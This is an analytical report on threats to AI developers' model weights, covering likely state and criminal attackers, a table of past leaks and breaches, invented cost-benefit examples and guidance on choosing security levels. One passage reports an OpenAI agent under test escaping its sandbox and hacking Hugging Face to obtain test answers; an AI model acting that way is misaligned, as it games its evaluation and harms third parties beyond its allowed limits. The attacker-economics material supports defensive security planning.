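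There is the least evidence about whether Iran would try to steal model weights. Google's threat analysts found that Iranian hackers have misused Gemini, but this shows only that they find such models useful. Iran would gain little from an expensive attack on a laboratory's weights if an open-weight model can write its phishing emails, so it is probably a greater threat to a developer's customers than to the developer.

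Allied intelligence services are also potential attackers. Kao and Tadepalli note that the original motive for America's Economic Espionage Act of 1996 was concern about France, which wanted a computer industry to compete with the American one. In Yoo and Lee's data, pairs of democracies spy on each other less, though this may partly reflect Western security companies' reluctance to expose their governments' allies. An ally can usually buy access to a model and would face serious diplomatic consequences if caught stealing one. Allies could have more reason to steal if the United States stopped selling its best models abroad. Akoto points out that Israel turned to clandestine methods to get military technology when it faced arms embargoes in the 1960s.

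### Who should expect a standard operation, and who a top-priority one

If China directed only five of its roughly 100 standard (OC4) operations a year at AI developers, it could attack five leading American laboratories every year. Five seems a conservative estimate given the US-China rivalry, the chip controls and the distillation campaigns. Every developer with closed models at or near the frontier should therefore expect routine standard operations against it, mainly from China and possibly from Russia. Strong developers of closed models outside America, such as Mistral, should probably expect some too.

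States are unlikely to steal weights from developers whose models are no better than the free ones. But even a small developer may face a standard operation if its models specialise in something a government badly wants, such as finding software flaws or designing weapons, or if its customers are the real target.

States can mount far fewer top-priority (OC5) operations, and they also want to use them against nuclear forces, military communications and the private conversations of foreign leaders. Such an operation takes years, so it makes sense only against a laboratory that the state expects to still be ahead when the operation succeeds, and probably only for models the laboratory keeps to itself.

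Only about two or three laboratories fit that description now. It seems more likely than not that at least one of them will face a top-priority operation in the next few years, if it hasn't already, but the chance for any particular one is lower. As long as their models are about equally good, a state would sensibly choose the one with the weakest defences. If one laboratory pulled clearly ahead, or a government came to believe that AI would decide its military position, the leader would become the obvious target even if its rivals had weaker security.

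## What has been taken from AI developers so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a government stole a leading laboratory's weights. But AI developers have lost other things, and the known cases are a rough test of attacker economics. The table leaves out the distillation campaigns, which copied models' abilities through ordinary queries.

| Date | Developer | Who did it | What they got or sought | Way in | Guardian that failed |
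|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Google | An engineer, Linwei Ding | Over 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets | His job | Google's monitoring of its own staff |
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Unknown intruder | Weights and source code | Code repositories | NovelAI's own security |
| March 2023 | Meta | Unknown holder of a copy | Weights of LLaMA | Meta's scheme for sharing the model with researchers | Meta's vetting, and whoever it trusted |
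| 2023 | OpenAI | Unknown hacker | Private information about its technology | Staff messaging system | OpenAI's own security |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A customer's employee | Weights of Miqu | The customer's copy | The customer |
| November 2025 | Suno | Unknown hacker | Mostly old source code | Not public | Suno's own security |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Nobody | Source code of Claude Code | Anthropic published it by mistake | Checks before release |
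| April 2026 | Anthropic | A private online group | Use of Mythos Preview, without the weights | A contractor's login | The contractor's access controls |
| May 2026 | Mistral and OpenAI | A criminal group, TeamPCP | Logins and source code | Poisoned programming tools | Checks on outside software |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | An OpenAI model under test | Answers to its test | A break-in over the internet | OpenAI's containment, then Hugging Face's security |

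### Three sets of weights that got out

NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, announced in October 2022 that someone had broken into its GitHub account, where it kept source code, and other repositories. The stolen files soon circulated as a free download. They included the weights of its picture generator, which NovelAI had made by fine-tuning the open-weight model Stable Diffusion.

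Easy access explains this theft better than profit does, since giving the weights away destroyed any price they might have had. An image model of that kind takes up only a few gigabytes, which an intruder can copy in minutes, and someone who had got into NovelAI's code could also reach its weights. An obscure developer can evidently lose its main product to someone with no obvious financial motive.

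Meta's LLaMA leaked the following March, when a link to it appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta had been sharing the model with researchers who applied for it. CyberScoop quoted a spokesperson saying that some people had tried to get around the approval process, so whoever leaked it may not have been a researcher.

The leaker made no money but spent almost nothing and ran little risk, because many people held the same files. Having that many copies also made a leak almost inevitable.

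Mistral lost Miqu in much the same way, through a single customer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a company with early access, according to VentureBeat. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that each weight was stored with fewer digits, which makes a model smaller and easier to share. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file to its source. A watermark should deter an employee who knows about it and fears dismissal, but it can't recover a leaked file.

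All three sets of weights ended up free online, and there is no public sign that anyone sold them first. That fits the earlier argument that stolen weights are hard to sell. But the public would be much less likely to learn of a theft if the thief sold the weights privately or ran them in secret.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, however, RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently. The cases were LLaMA and Miqu.

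Both statements can be true, because one is about theft and the other about leaks. They conflict only under the stricter definition of theft, which would probably cover both leaks.

RAND probably wrote "arguably" with Miqu in mind. According to The Decoder, Miqu beat every model except GPT-4 on one test, but Mistral had built it on Meta's Llama 2 and already considered Miqu old.

The NovelAI case is the clearest theft of the three, because an outsider broke in and took the weights. Neither count includes it, probably because both works are about the most capable general-purpose models and NovelAI's was a modified image generator. At least one weight theft has therefore come to light, though none of frontier weights.

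The incidents of 2026 don't seem to have changed this. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an intruder or spy copying a frontier developer's weights. There are two leaks by people outside the company who had a copy, and one theft from a small developer.

### Linwei Ding and other departing staff

Ding joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes the material as information on the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. It included chip designs meant to reduce Google's dependence on Nvidia.

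He uploaded the files to his personal Google Cloud account over about a year. In 2023 he founded a company, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. That December, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. He was under arrest by March 2024.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).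 Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The US government has continued to treat the case as a matter between states. In October it sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three related funds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them. The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets, so the government can sanction people whom prosecutors could not convict of spying.

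Attacker economics explains Ding's theft fairly well. He had his own use for the secrets, so he didn't need a buyer, and his job gave him access. He took know-how, which would help a new company more than one finished model would. He may not have chosen it over model weights, though, because an engineer working on data centres might have been unable to open the weights.

The case is less reassuring about developers' security. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling reported in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If someone that disorganized could copy files for a year at a company as experienced in security as Google, a careful thief could probably do better.

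Ding's sentence also weakens the argument that prison deters insiders. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years, and he got less than one year for all seven. If an employee therefore expects one year instead of ten, S in the formula for the attacker's gain is much smaller, although arrest and the end of a career at Google are penalties too.

Rival laboratories also sue each other over similar material. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. Such a lawsuit gives only one side's account, and a company losing staff has reasons to sue even if little was taken. The disputes do show that a rival can legally hire the person who knows how to train the model, an alternative to theft that doesn't exist for ordinary goods.

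### What outside hackers reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. *The New York Times* made the breach public in July 2024. OpenAI reportedly believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a government. An outsider is likely to end up in staff messages because everyone in the company needs access to them, while only some employees need access to the weights.

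Suno, which makes an AI music generator, lost source code in a similar intrusion that it discovered in November 2025. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reports that Suno said most of the code was outdated and no sensitive personal information was compromised, although the stolen data reportedly included email addresses and phone numbers for hundreds of thousands of customers. The code reportedly revealed how Suno had collected millions of songs for training. These details are embarrassing and possibly useful to people suing the company, but they aren't much use for running a rival service.

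The May 2026 attack was scalable. TeamPCP tampered with widely used software packages so that they collected logins from any machine that installed them. Notebookcheck (2026) lists GitHub, OpenAI and Mistral as confirmed victims, and GitHub alone lost about 3,800 internal repositories. Schechter and Smith modelled this situation, in which an attacker recovers the cost of exploiting one weakness by using it against many victims. Such an attack can hit an AI developer even if the attackers never considered its models.

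TeamPCP then offered about 450 Mistral repositories for sale, a rare clue to what such material fetches. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* put the asking price at roughly $25,000, or about $56 a repository, for 5 gigabytes of code that included training and fine-tuning tools. The group threatened to publish everything for free if it found no buyer. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. An early Hackread report, *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, noted that no public evidence showed the files were genuine.

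The asking price is poor evidence of what a buyer would pay, because the sellers are criminals who may be lying. It was also partly a ransom demand, since the threat to publish gave Mistral the best reason to buy. Still, the sellers would presumably have asked for more if they had thought that competitors or governments would compete for a leading European developer's training code. The price is weaker evidence of what weights are worth, because 5 gigabytes is far too small to hold a frontier model's weights.

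### Mythos Preview and the contractor's login

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give a few companies early access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. People in a private online forum were using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They also had to find the model, and according to Fortune (2026), they guessed its location from details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. The earlier theft therefore saved them some of the work of finding the model. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

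The group could send questions to the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

The people who gained access to this model were enthusiasts who collect information about unreleased models, and they reportedly didn't use it for hacking. Anyone ranking likely attackers by what they stood to gain would have put states and serious hacking groups first. Of Clarke's six attributes of goods that attract thieves, "enjoyable" describes this case best, though it had seemed the least relevant to AI models.

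The enthusiasts are also the kind of attacker most likely to be noticed. The Next Web reports that they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. An intelligence agency with the same login would have kept quiet, and the published accounts don't rule out that an agency had that login too.

The month before, a badly configured publishing system at Anthropic had revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and a packaging error had then exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). A theory of how attackers choose targets can't predict accidental leaks, but it does suggest that they help later attackers, who can study whatever got out, much as the forum used the Mercor data.

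### Insiders, partners and intruders

Eight cases remain after excluding Anthropic's packaging error and the AI agent at Hugging Face. Four involved an employee, a partner or somebody given a copy (Ding, LLaMA, Miqu and Mythos Preview). In the other four, outsiders broke in (NovelAI, OpenAI's messages, Suno and TeamPCP). These cases therefore don't support the idea that insiders cause most losses.

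The two groups differ more in what they reached. People who started with some trusted access obtained two sets of weights and a year's worth of Google's trade secrets, and were able to use Anthropic's most closely held model. The outsiders mostly got messages, logins and source code, and the only weights they took belonged to a small company. This is roughly what one would expect if developers guard the weights better than their other systems but have to give staff and partners access to them.

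Accessibility also seems to matter more than value. None of the best closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is on the list of stolen weights, though they should head it if attackers simply went for the most valuable weights. The weights that got out were ones the developer had shared or had left within reach of its code. This is consistent with the ransomware data, in which most gangs broke in wherever they could. But the best closed models could be missing from the list either because the leading laboratories have good security or because successful thefts from them have stayed secret.

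Eight cases are far too few for meaningful percentages. Even if they were a random sample of all incidents, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share involving insiders and partners would run from 16 to 84 per cent. They are also far from a random sample, because in at least five of the eight, the people responsible published what they had, advertised it or showed it to a journalist. The record is therefore bound to overrepresent leakers, hobbyists and boastful criminals relative to people who wanted to keep a model to themselves.

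State operations are the biggest gap in the list because they rarely become public. Bengio and colleagues mention an intrusion into Microsoft's email, which shows that hackers can get deep into a company that hosts other developers' models, but reading email is very different from copying weights. Of the eight cases, American prosecutors had tied only Ding's to a foreign government, and the court found too little evidence that he meant to help it, so the list includes no confirmed state theft.

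A single case can still prove that a route works. Developers can't assume that a paying customer will keep a copy safe, as Miqu showed, or that a restricted launch will keep a model restricted for even a day, as Mythos Preview showed. They can check whether they are exposed to these failures without knowing how common such failures are.

These cases test the theory less strictly than a forecast would, because it is easy to find a motive and an opportunity after the event, and the record doesn't list the developers that attackers considered and left alone. The cases do count against any version of the theory that includes only profit and espionage. Of the four in which someone got weights or the use of a model, three look like the work of enthusiasts, and the thief in the fourth, at NovelAI, is unknown.

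### A break-in without a thief

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an AI agent's hacking skills inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. The agent got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. It was looking for the answers to the test, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

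The agent appears to have chosen Hugging Face for much the same reasons a burglar chooses a house. It was a likely place to find something useful, and the agent could reach it.

The rest of the theory doesn't fit this case. Attacker economics is about who wants to steal and what they would gain, but here nobody wanted anything from Hugging Face. The answers were useful only for completing a test that OpenAI had set. An analyst listing Hugging Face's likely attackers by motive would have had no reason to include OpenAI.

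Prison can't deter an agent, so any penalty would have to fall on the company running it, which hadn't chosen the attack. The attempt used computing that OpenAI was already paying for. With C and qS both close to zero for the agent, even a trivial gain would make an attack worthwhile under the formula, which then gives little help in predicting which targets are safe.

Predicting such incidents requires different information: what tasks companies give their agents, what would help complete those tasks, and how well the sandbox contains the agents. None of the published accounts suggests that the agent was after model weights. But an agent might go after another developer's weights if they would help it finish its task, even if nobody at the company running it wanted to steal them. The most useful guardian in that case is the company running the agent, because it can stop the attack before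 the victim knows about it.

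## Matching developers to attackers

Too few thefts from AI developers are publicly known to show which attackers prefer which developers. An alternative is to estimate what each developer's weights are worth to each attacker, the chance of a successful theft and its cost, and then compare the results. Nobody seems to have published a model that does this for AI developers, whether or not it draws on criminology, but several works cover part of it.

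### The nearest published models

Murray and colleagues model the attackers in the most detail. Their nine scenarios include ransomware at OC3 and disruption of infrastructure at OC4. They estimated the risk in each scenario without AI and then with it. For one scenario, nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. For the larger set, language models simulated the experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

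Their estimates include "target uplift", or how much AI helps an attacker take on larger, more valuable and better defended victims. That would be useful for predicting weight theft, but the scenarios don't compare one AI developer with another, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their human experts also disagreed far more about the number of attackers and attempts, where a matching model most needs to be accurate, than about the chance of success.

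Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The scheme is meant to help developers of open-weight models specify which misusers they have in mind when they test a model before release. It could describe weight thieves too, but it leaves out what the attacker wants. An extortion crew and a team of industrial spies with the same skills and budget would get the same profile, even if they stole from different developers.

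*Deviant Machines* (2026) applies routine activity theory to AI, but its offenders are misbehaving AI agents. Besides the guardian who protects a target, it considers a handler, who restrains the offender, and a place manager, who controls the setting. Monitoring and instructions act as the handler, and whoever runs the sandbox is the place manager. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security systems picked up a signal but did not escalate it, so *Deviant Machines* treats the guardian as present but not capable.

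The same roles help explain why some weight thieves are harder to stop. A disgruntled employee has possible handlers, such as a manager or a worried spouse. State hackers answer to the government that sent them, so the developer has to rely on guardians and place managers.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) matches one kind of developer with one kind of attacker. It assumes that a laboratory close to fully automating AI research will face top-priority state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, because states have strong incentives to acquire this ability or keep rivals from getting it. The assumption is plausible, but the standard doesn't derive it by comparing possible targets. A state that only wants to hold back a rival might sabotage the model instead of stealing it.

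### Four imaginary developers and two thieves

In a hypothetical example of a matching model, an extortion crew and a state are considering four developers as targets. Developer A is a leading closed laboratory, B is a mid-sized developer of closed models, C is a small company with a specialised biology model, and D publishes open weights. An attacker's expected gain is the value of the weights times the chance of success, minus the cost of the attack. The example ignores penalties.

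| Developer | Thief | Value of the weights | Chance of success | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extortion crew | $10 million | 1% | $0.5 million | −$0.4 million |
| B | Extortion crew | $2 million | 10% | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| C | Extortion crew | $0.5 million | 20% | $0.05 million | $0.05 million |
| A | State | $1 billion | 5% | $10 million | $40 million |
| B | State | $50 million | 30% | $2 million | $13 million |
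| C | State | $20 million | 50% | $1 million | $9 million |
| D | Either | Nothing | – | – | No reason to steal the weights |

The crew gains most by attacking B and would lose money attacking A, which is the state's best target. Neither would choose C first, although it is the easiest to steal from. D has no weights worth stealing, but a thief may still want its customer records, its cloud computing keys or a model it has not yet published.

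The state's order of preference depends on it being short of skilled teams and wanting the most from each one. If it were short of money instead, it would start with C, where it gains $9 per dollar spent, compared with $6.50 at B and $4 at A. Intelligence agencies probably run out of good people before money, so A is still the more likely choice.

The values are the least reliable part of the table. The crew's $10 million for A is plausible, since Surnow reports in *Who Pays?* that the law firm Weil Gotshal paid hackers $19 million in 2026, but that figure also has to allow for the chance that the laboratory refuses to pay. The state's valuation of C could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A government with a biological weapons programme might want C's model badly, and if it valued the model at more than $82 million, C would replace A as its best target.

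A developer would have trouble filling in the state attacker's rows on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. Developers can estimate their own defences fairly well but have to guess how much a foreign agency wants their weights.

### Cheaper attacks and better guarding

Two variations on the example show how easily the matches can change. In the first, every attack costs a tenth as much. In the second, costs stay the same, but A improves its security enough to cut the state's chance of success from 5 to 0.5 per cent.

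| Thief and target | Original gain | With costs ten times lower | With better guarding at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew at A | −$0.4 million | $0.05 million | −$0.4 million |
| Crew at B | $0.1 million | $0.19 million | $0.1 million |
| Crew at C | $0.05 million | $0.095 million | $0.05 million |
| State at A | $40 million | $49 million | −$5 million |
| State at B | $13 million | $14.8 million | $13 million |
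| State at C | $9 million | $9.9 million | $9 million |

Lower costs make A worth attacking, but it is still the crew's worst option of the three. Even if attacks were free, the crew would expect $200,000 from B and only $100,000 from A. But at the original costs, the crew would choose A if its chance of success there rose above 6 per cent and its chances elsewhere stayed the same.

lucavauda argues that when costs fall a thousandfold, attackers no longer need to select targets and can rely on the volume of attempts. With costs ten times lower, the $500,000 that used to buy one attempt at A buys ten. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance, at least one succeeds 9.6 per cent of the time, and the crew gains about $456,000 on average. But ten attempts at B cost only $100,000 and bring in about $1.2 million after costs. The crew still has a reason to choose, at least until B notices the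 first few attempts and the odds change.

A would stop being the state's best target well before attacking it became unprofitable. B becomes the more profitable target once the state's chance of success at A drops below 2.3 per cent, and an attack on A only breaks even at 1 per cent. The state might then attack B even though B had changed nothing, but studies of displacement suggest that some attackers would give up instead. If the cost of an attack also fell tenfold, the state would gain $4 million by attacking A despite its better security. A would have to cut the state's chance of success to below 0.1 per cent to make the attack unprofitable again.

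The table also treats the attacker's effort as fixed. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender chooses its defences first, and the attacker sees them before deciding how much effort to spend searching for a flaw. The attacker pays c for each unit of effort, finds flaws at rate r per unit, and gains v for each day that a flaw remains usable. Let m be the rate at which the defender removes the flaw before anyone uses it, and μ the rate at which it repairs the damage afterwards. If all these events occur at random at constant rates, searching is worthwhile only when:

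rv/(mμ) > c

If AI halves the cost of searching, the defender has to double m or μ to keep the attacker away. This reasoning fits an intruder who profits for as long as access lasts, for instance by reading staff messages. It fits weight theft less well, because a copied model remains useful after the developer fixes the flaw. Quick repair protects the weights only if it interrupts the copying, which is more likely when the file is large and the connection is slow.

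*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which an attacker and a defender both invest in AI. The attacker's AI makes a break-in more likely and also weakens the defender's AI defences. The more of these defences there are, the more the attacker gains by investing in ways to defeat them. If A relied on AI to spot intruders, a state might respond by spending more on its own AI, and A's improvement to 0.5 per cent might not last. A hardware limit on outgoing traffic should hold up better, because it gives the attacker's AI less to learn to fool.

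Each of these two models has a single attacker and a single defender, so neither shows where a discouraged attacker would go next.

### What the table leaves out

Anthropic has considered many more attackers than the table lists. Stelling and colleagues quote a version of its safety policy that also covers hacktivists, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees.

Employees already work at one developer, so they choose only whether to steal. That decision depends heavily on penalties, which the table ignores. Suppose an employee of A has an even chance of getting the weights to a buyer for $2 million, which makes the average payoff $1 million. If the employee also faces a 30 per cent chance of a punishment they would pay $5 million to avoid, the theft loses them $500,000 on average. If the chance of punishment is only 10 per cent, they gain $500,000 on average.

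A state can also recruit that employee. If a $5 million bribe doubled its chance of success at A to 10 per cent, its total cost would rise to $15 million and its expected gain from $40 million to $85 million. The table's figures for the state at A would understate the threat.

A rival company would need its own rows. It might be able to hire A's researchers or distill A's model, which would lower what it would pay for stolen weights. A court could also shut down its business. It might care more about B than A if B makes the product it competes with.

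An activist who wants AI to be free for everyone gets no money from a leak, so a dollar value won't predict whom they target. They would presumably prefer a famous closed model like A's and have no interest in D's. If the activist leaked A's weights, the crew would have nothing left to threaten A with, and the state could download the weights without breaking in.

The number of thieves also affects a developer's risk. The chances below assume that every attempt is independent. C is safe if the crew and the state each attack only their best target, but it becomes the most likely of the three to lose its weights if both have the resources to attack every developer that offers them a positive gain.

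| Developer | Chance of theft if each thief picks one target | Chance of theft if each attacks every worthwhile target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 37% |
| C | 0% | 60% |

Attacking all three would cost the state $13 million, which a rich government could afford. If it did attack all three, better security at A would not increase the risk to B, because the state would be attacking B anyway. The prediction for a small developer therefore depends less on its own value or defences than on whether attackers have spare teams.

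### Are skilled attackers becoming less scarce?

C gets some protection from the shortage of expert hackers, who have better targets. *Offense at Scale*, an essay by the security company Irregular, calls this shortage "attacker scarcity" and argues that AI is ending it by making the expert steps of an attack cheap. AI can do this by speeding up the steps that used to need a specialist, even if it can't carry out a whole attack on its own.

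Fixed costs explain why cheaper attacks matter so much for small targets. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing the program that exploits it. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times cheaper. If the smaller program costs $50,000 to attack and yields $1 per user (invented figures), the attacker loses $40,000. If the attack costs a tenth as much, the attacker makes $5,000.

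Two RAND studies show how quickly AI's usefulness to beginners changed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the differences were generally too small to rule out chance. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

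In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which can run programs as well as suggest them. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The person supervising it needed no hacking knowledge and mostly restarted stuck programs.

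The cost did fall, but nobody was defending the test systems, so the result applies better to a small developer with unpatched software than to a leading laboratory whose staff would notice an intruder. One agent also saved time by using the progress that an earlier agent had left on a system, so a company that cleans up only partly after a break-in could make the next one faster.

More computing helps with longer attacks too. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, including a company network that took 32 steps to attack. Each doubling of the computing spent on a run improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore partly replace scarce experts with money, but each further improvement costs more than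 the last.

The models are also improving fast at hacking. Lyptus Research estimates that the length of hacking task AI can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out in February, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert about three hours. If the doubling continued at the same pace, models would succeed half the time on tasks of about ten hours by December.

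Evidence from real attacks is patchier. In 2025, Guo and colleagues wrote that most AI-driven attacks on software were still research demonstrations, while AI-assisted fraud against people was already widespread. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a more recent attacker who gave Claude vague instructions and let it find exposed services, write the attack code and collect the data. The attacker succeeded despite apparently having little skill. The attack used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and according to Lawfare, an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same work.

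Some claims that attacks are getting cheaper leave out much of the cost. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack, and estimates that each run, at 23,000 tokens, would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5 prices. That estimate covers the model's output but not failed attempts, negotiations or laundering the ransom. An extortion crew that wants weights also has to move a very large file, and AI can make that file smaller only by helping to compress it.

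### More flaws but a steady share exploited

The number of known software flaws rose sharply in 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of flaws by 13 November. Another count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI.

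The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has also doubled, from 670 to roughly 1,400. These counts don't show how many organisations were attacked, because criminals may use one flaw against thousands of victims and another against a single company.

Google's figures also point to an increase, though a smaller one. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025, about 11 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, about 18 a month. Google evidently counts far fewer flaws as exploited than VulnCheck does, so only the trends are comparable.

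Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* gives a calmer account, attributing part of the increase to organisations adding old flaws to their records and reporting that the number of flaws needing urgent repair has stayed flat. But the year's total was far above 66,000 by November, so Google's later count probably deserves more weight.

AI seems so far to have helped people more with finding flaws than with exploiting them, according to a VulnCheck researcher whose view is reported in Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery (1.3 per cent), which is close to the rate for all flaws.

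This comparison can't show how much AI helps attackers, because it covers only flaws that somebody reported. A spy agency that finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it out of the catalogue. Attackers can also use AI to exploit flaws that other people found. They might have it study a published fix and work out how to attack customers who haven't installed it, which Google's analysts think may be easier than finding a new flaw.

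An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time between the publication of a vulnerability and an attack fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. A developer that installs fixes once a week used to be exposed for a few days at a time and is now exposed for most of the week.

B and C are likely to be affected by this before A. VulnCheck found attackers exploiting tools for building models, gateways to AI services, agents and workflow software, and a small developer may run several of these with nobody assigned to update them. A tenfold fall in the cost of breaking into such a company is plausible. At a leading laboratory, finding a way in is only part of the expense, and the cost of staying hidden or recruiting an employee has probably fallen much less.

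Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, but not all of them have access to the best models. Surnow notes that only about 50 organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos model in its first two months and about 200 after that, mostly large companies that already had strong security. She expects small and foreign firms to lose the most. If C can't use the best models to find its own flaws, a crew is more likely to succeed against it, so more crews will find C worth attacking.

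## Setting security levels from value, accessibility and guardianship

A developer that has estimated who would gain from stealing its weights can use the estimate to choose a security level. The simplest rule is to protect against the strongest attacker who would gain. Official standards don't yet help much with this choice. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that future standards could define, among other things, clear criteria for when each level applies.

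### Value picks the attacker

RAND's budget ceilings show roughly how much weights must be worth before each kind of operation is profitable. The calculation uses the attacker's chance of success if the developer stopped one level short, such as an OC4 operation's chance against SL3. The table uses an invented figure of one in four throughout.

| Operation at full budget | Cost | Value at which theft breaks even | Level needed above that value |
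|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | $4,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | $40,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | $1 million | $4 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | $10 million | $40 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | $1 billion | $4 billion | SL5 |

Weights worth $100 million to a capable state therefore need SL4, and SL5 makes sense only for weights that a state values at more than $4 billion. A state that already owns nine-tenths of the tools it needs would break even at a tenth of these values. But a state with other good uses for its hackers will want to do much better than break even, which raises the thresholds.

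Each attacker needs its own valuation. A gang might struggle to get $4 million for weights that a government values at $1 billion.

### Cutting exposure, then adding guards

The developer next lists every path to the weights and closes the ones that are cheap to close. Suppose the paths are a forgotten backup, the accounts of 200 employees who can open the file, and the main servers. The table shows a state's expected gain from each path if the weights are worth $50 million, as for the mid-sized developer in the earlier example, or $1 billion, as for the leading laboratory. The costs and chances are again invented.

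| Path | Cost | Chance of success | Gain if the weights are worth $50 million | Gain if they are worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten backup | $50,000 | 30% | $15 million | $300 million |
| One of 200 staff accounts | $1 million | 10% | $4 million | $99 million |
| One of 20 staff accounts | $1 million | 1% | −$0.5 million | $9 million |
| Main servers | $10 million | 2% | −$9 million | $10 million |

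Deleting the backup costs almost nothing and removes the attacker's best path. Cutting the number of accounts from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of a theft through one of them to about 1 per cent, if all accounts are equally easy to take over. After these two changes, no remaining path at the mid-sized developer is profitable for an attacker, and the developer hasn't had to buy any new monitoring.

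At the leading laboratory, the state would still gain from theft through either remaining path, so guardianship has to remove that gain. Guards would have to stop nine in ten of the thefts that would otherwise succeed through an account, and half of those through the servers. Watching 20 accounts is also easier than watching 200.

If no realistic defence would make theft unprofitable for a state, the developer can only try to be a less attractive target than the state's other targets. This is less reliable than making theft unprofitable.

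### Three developers

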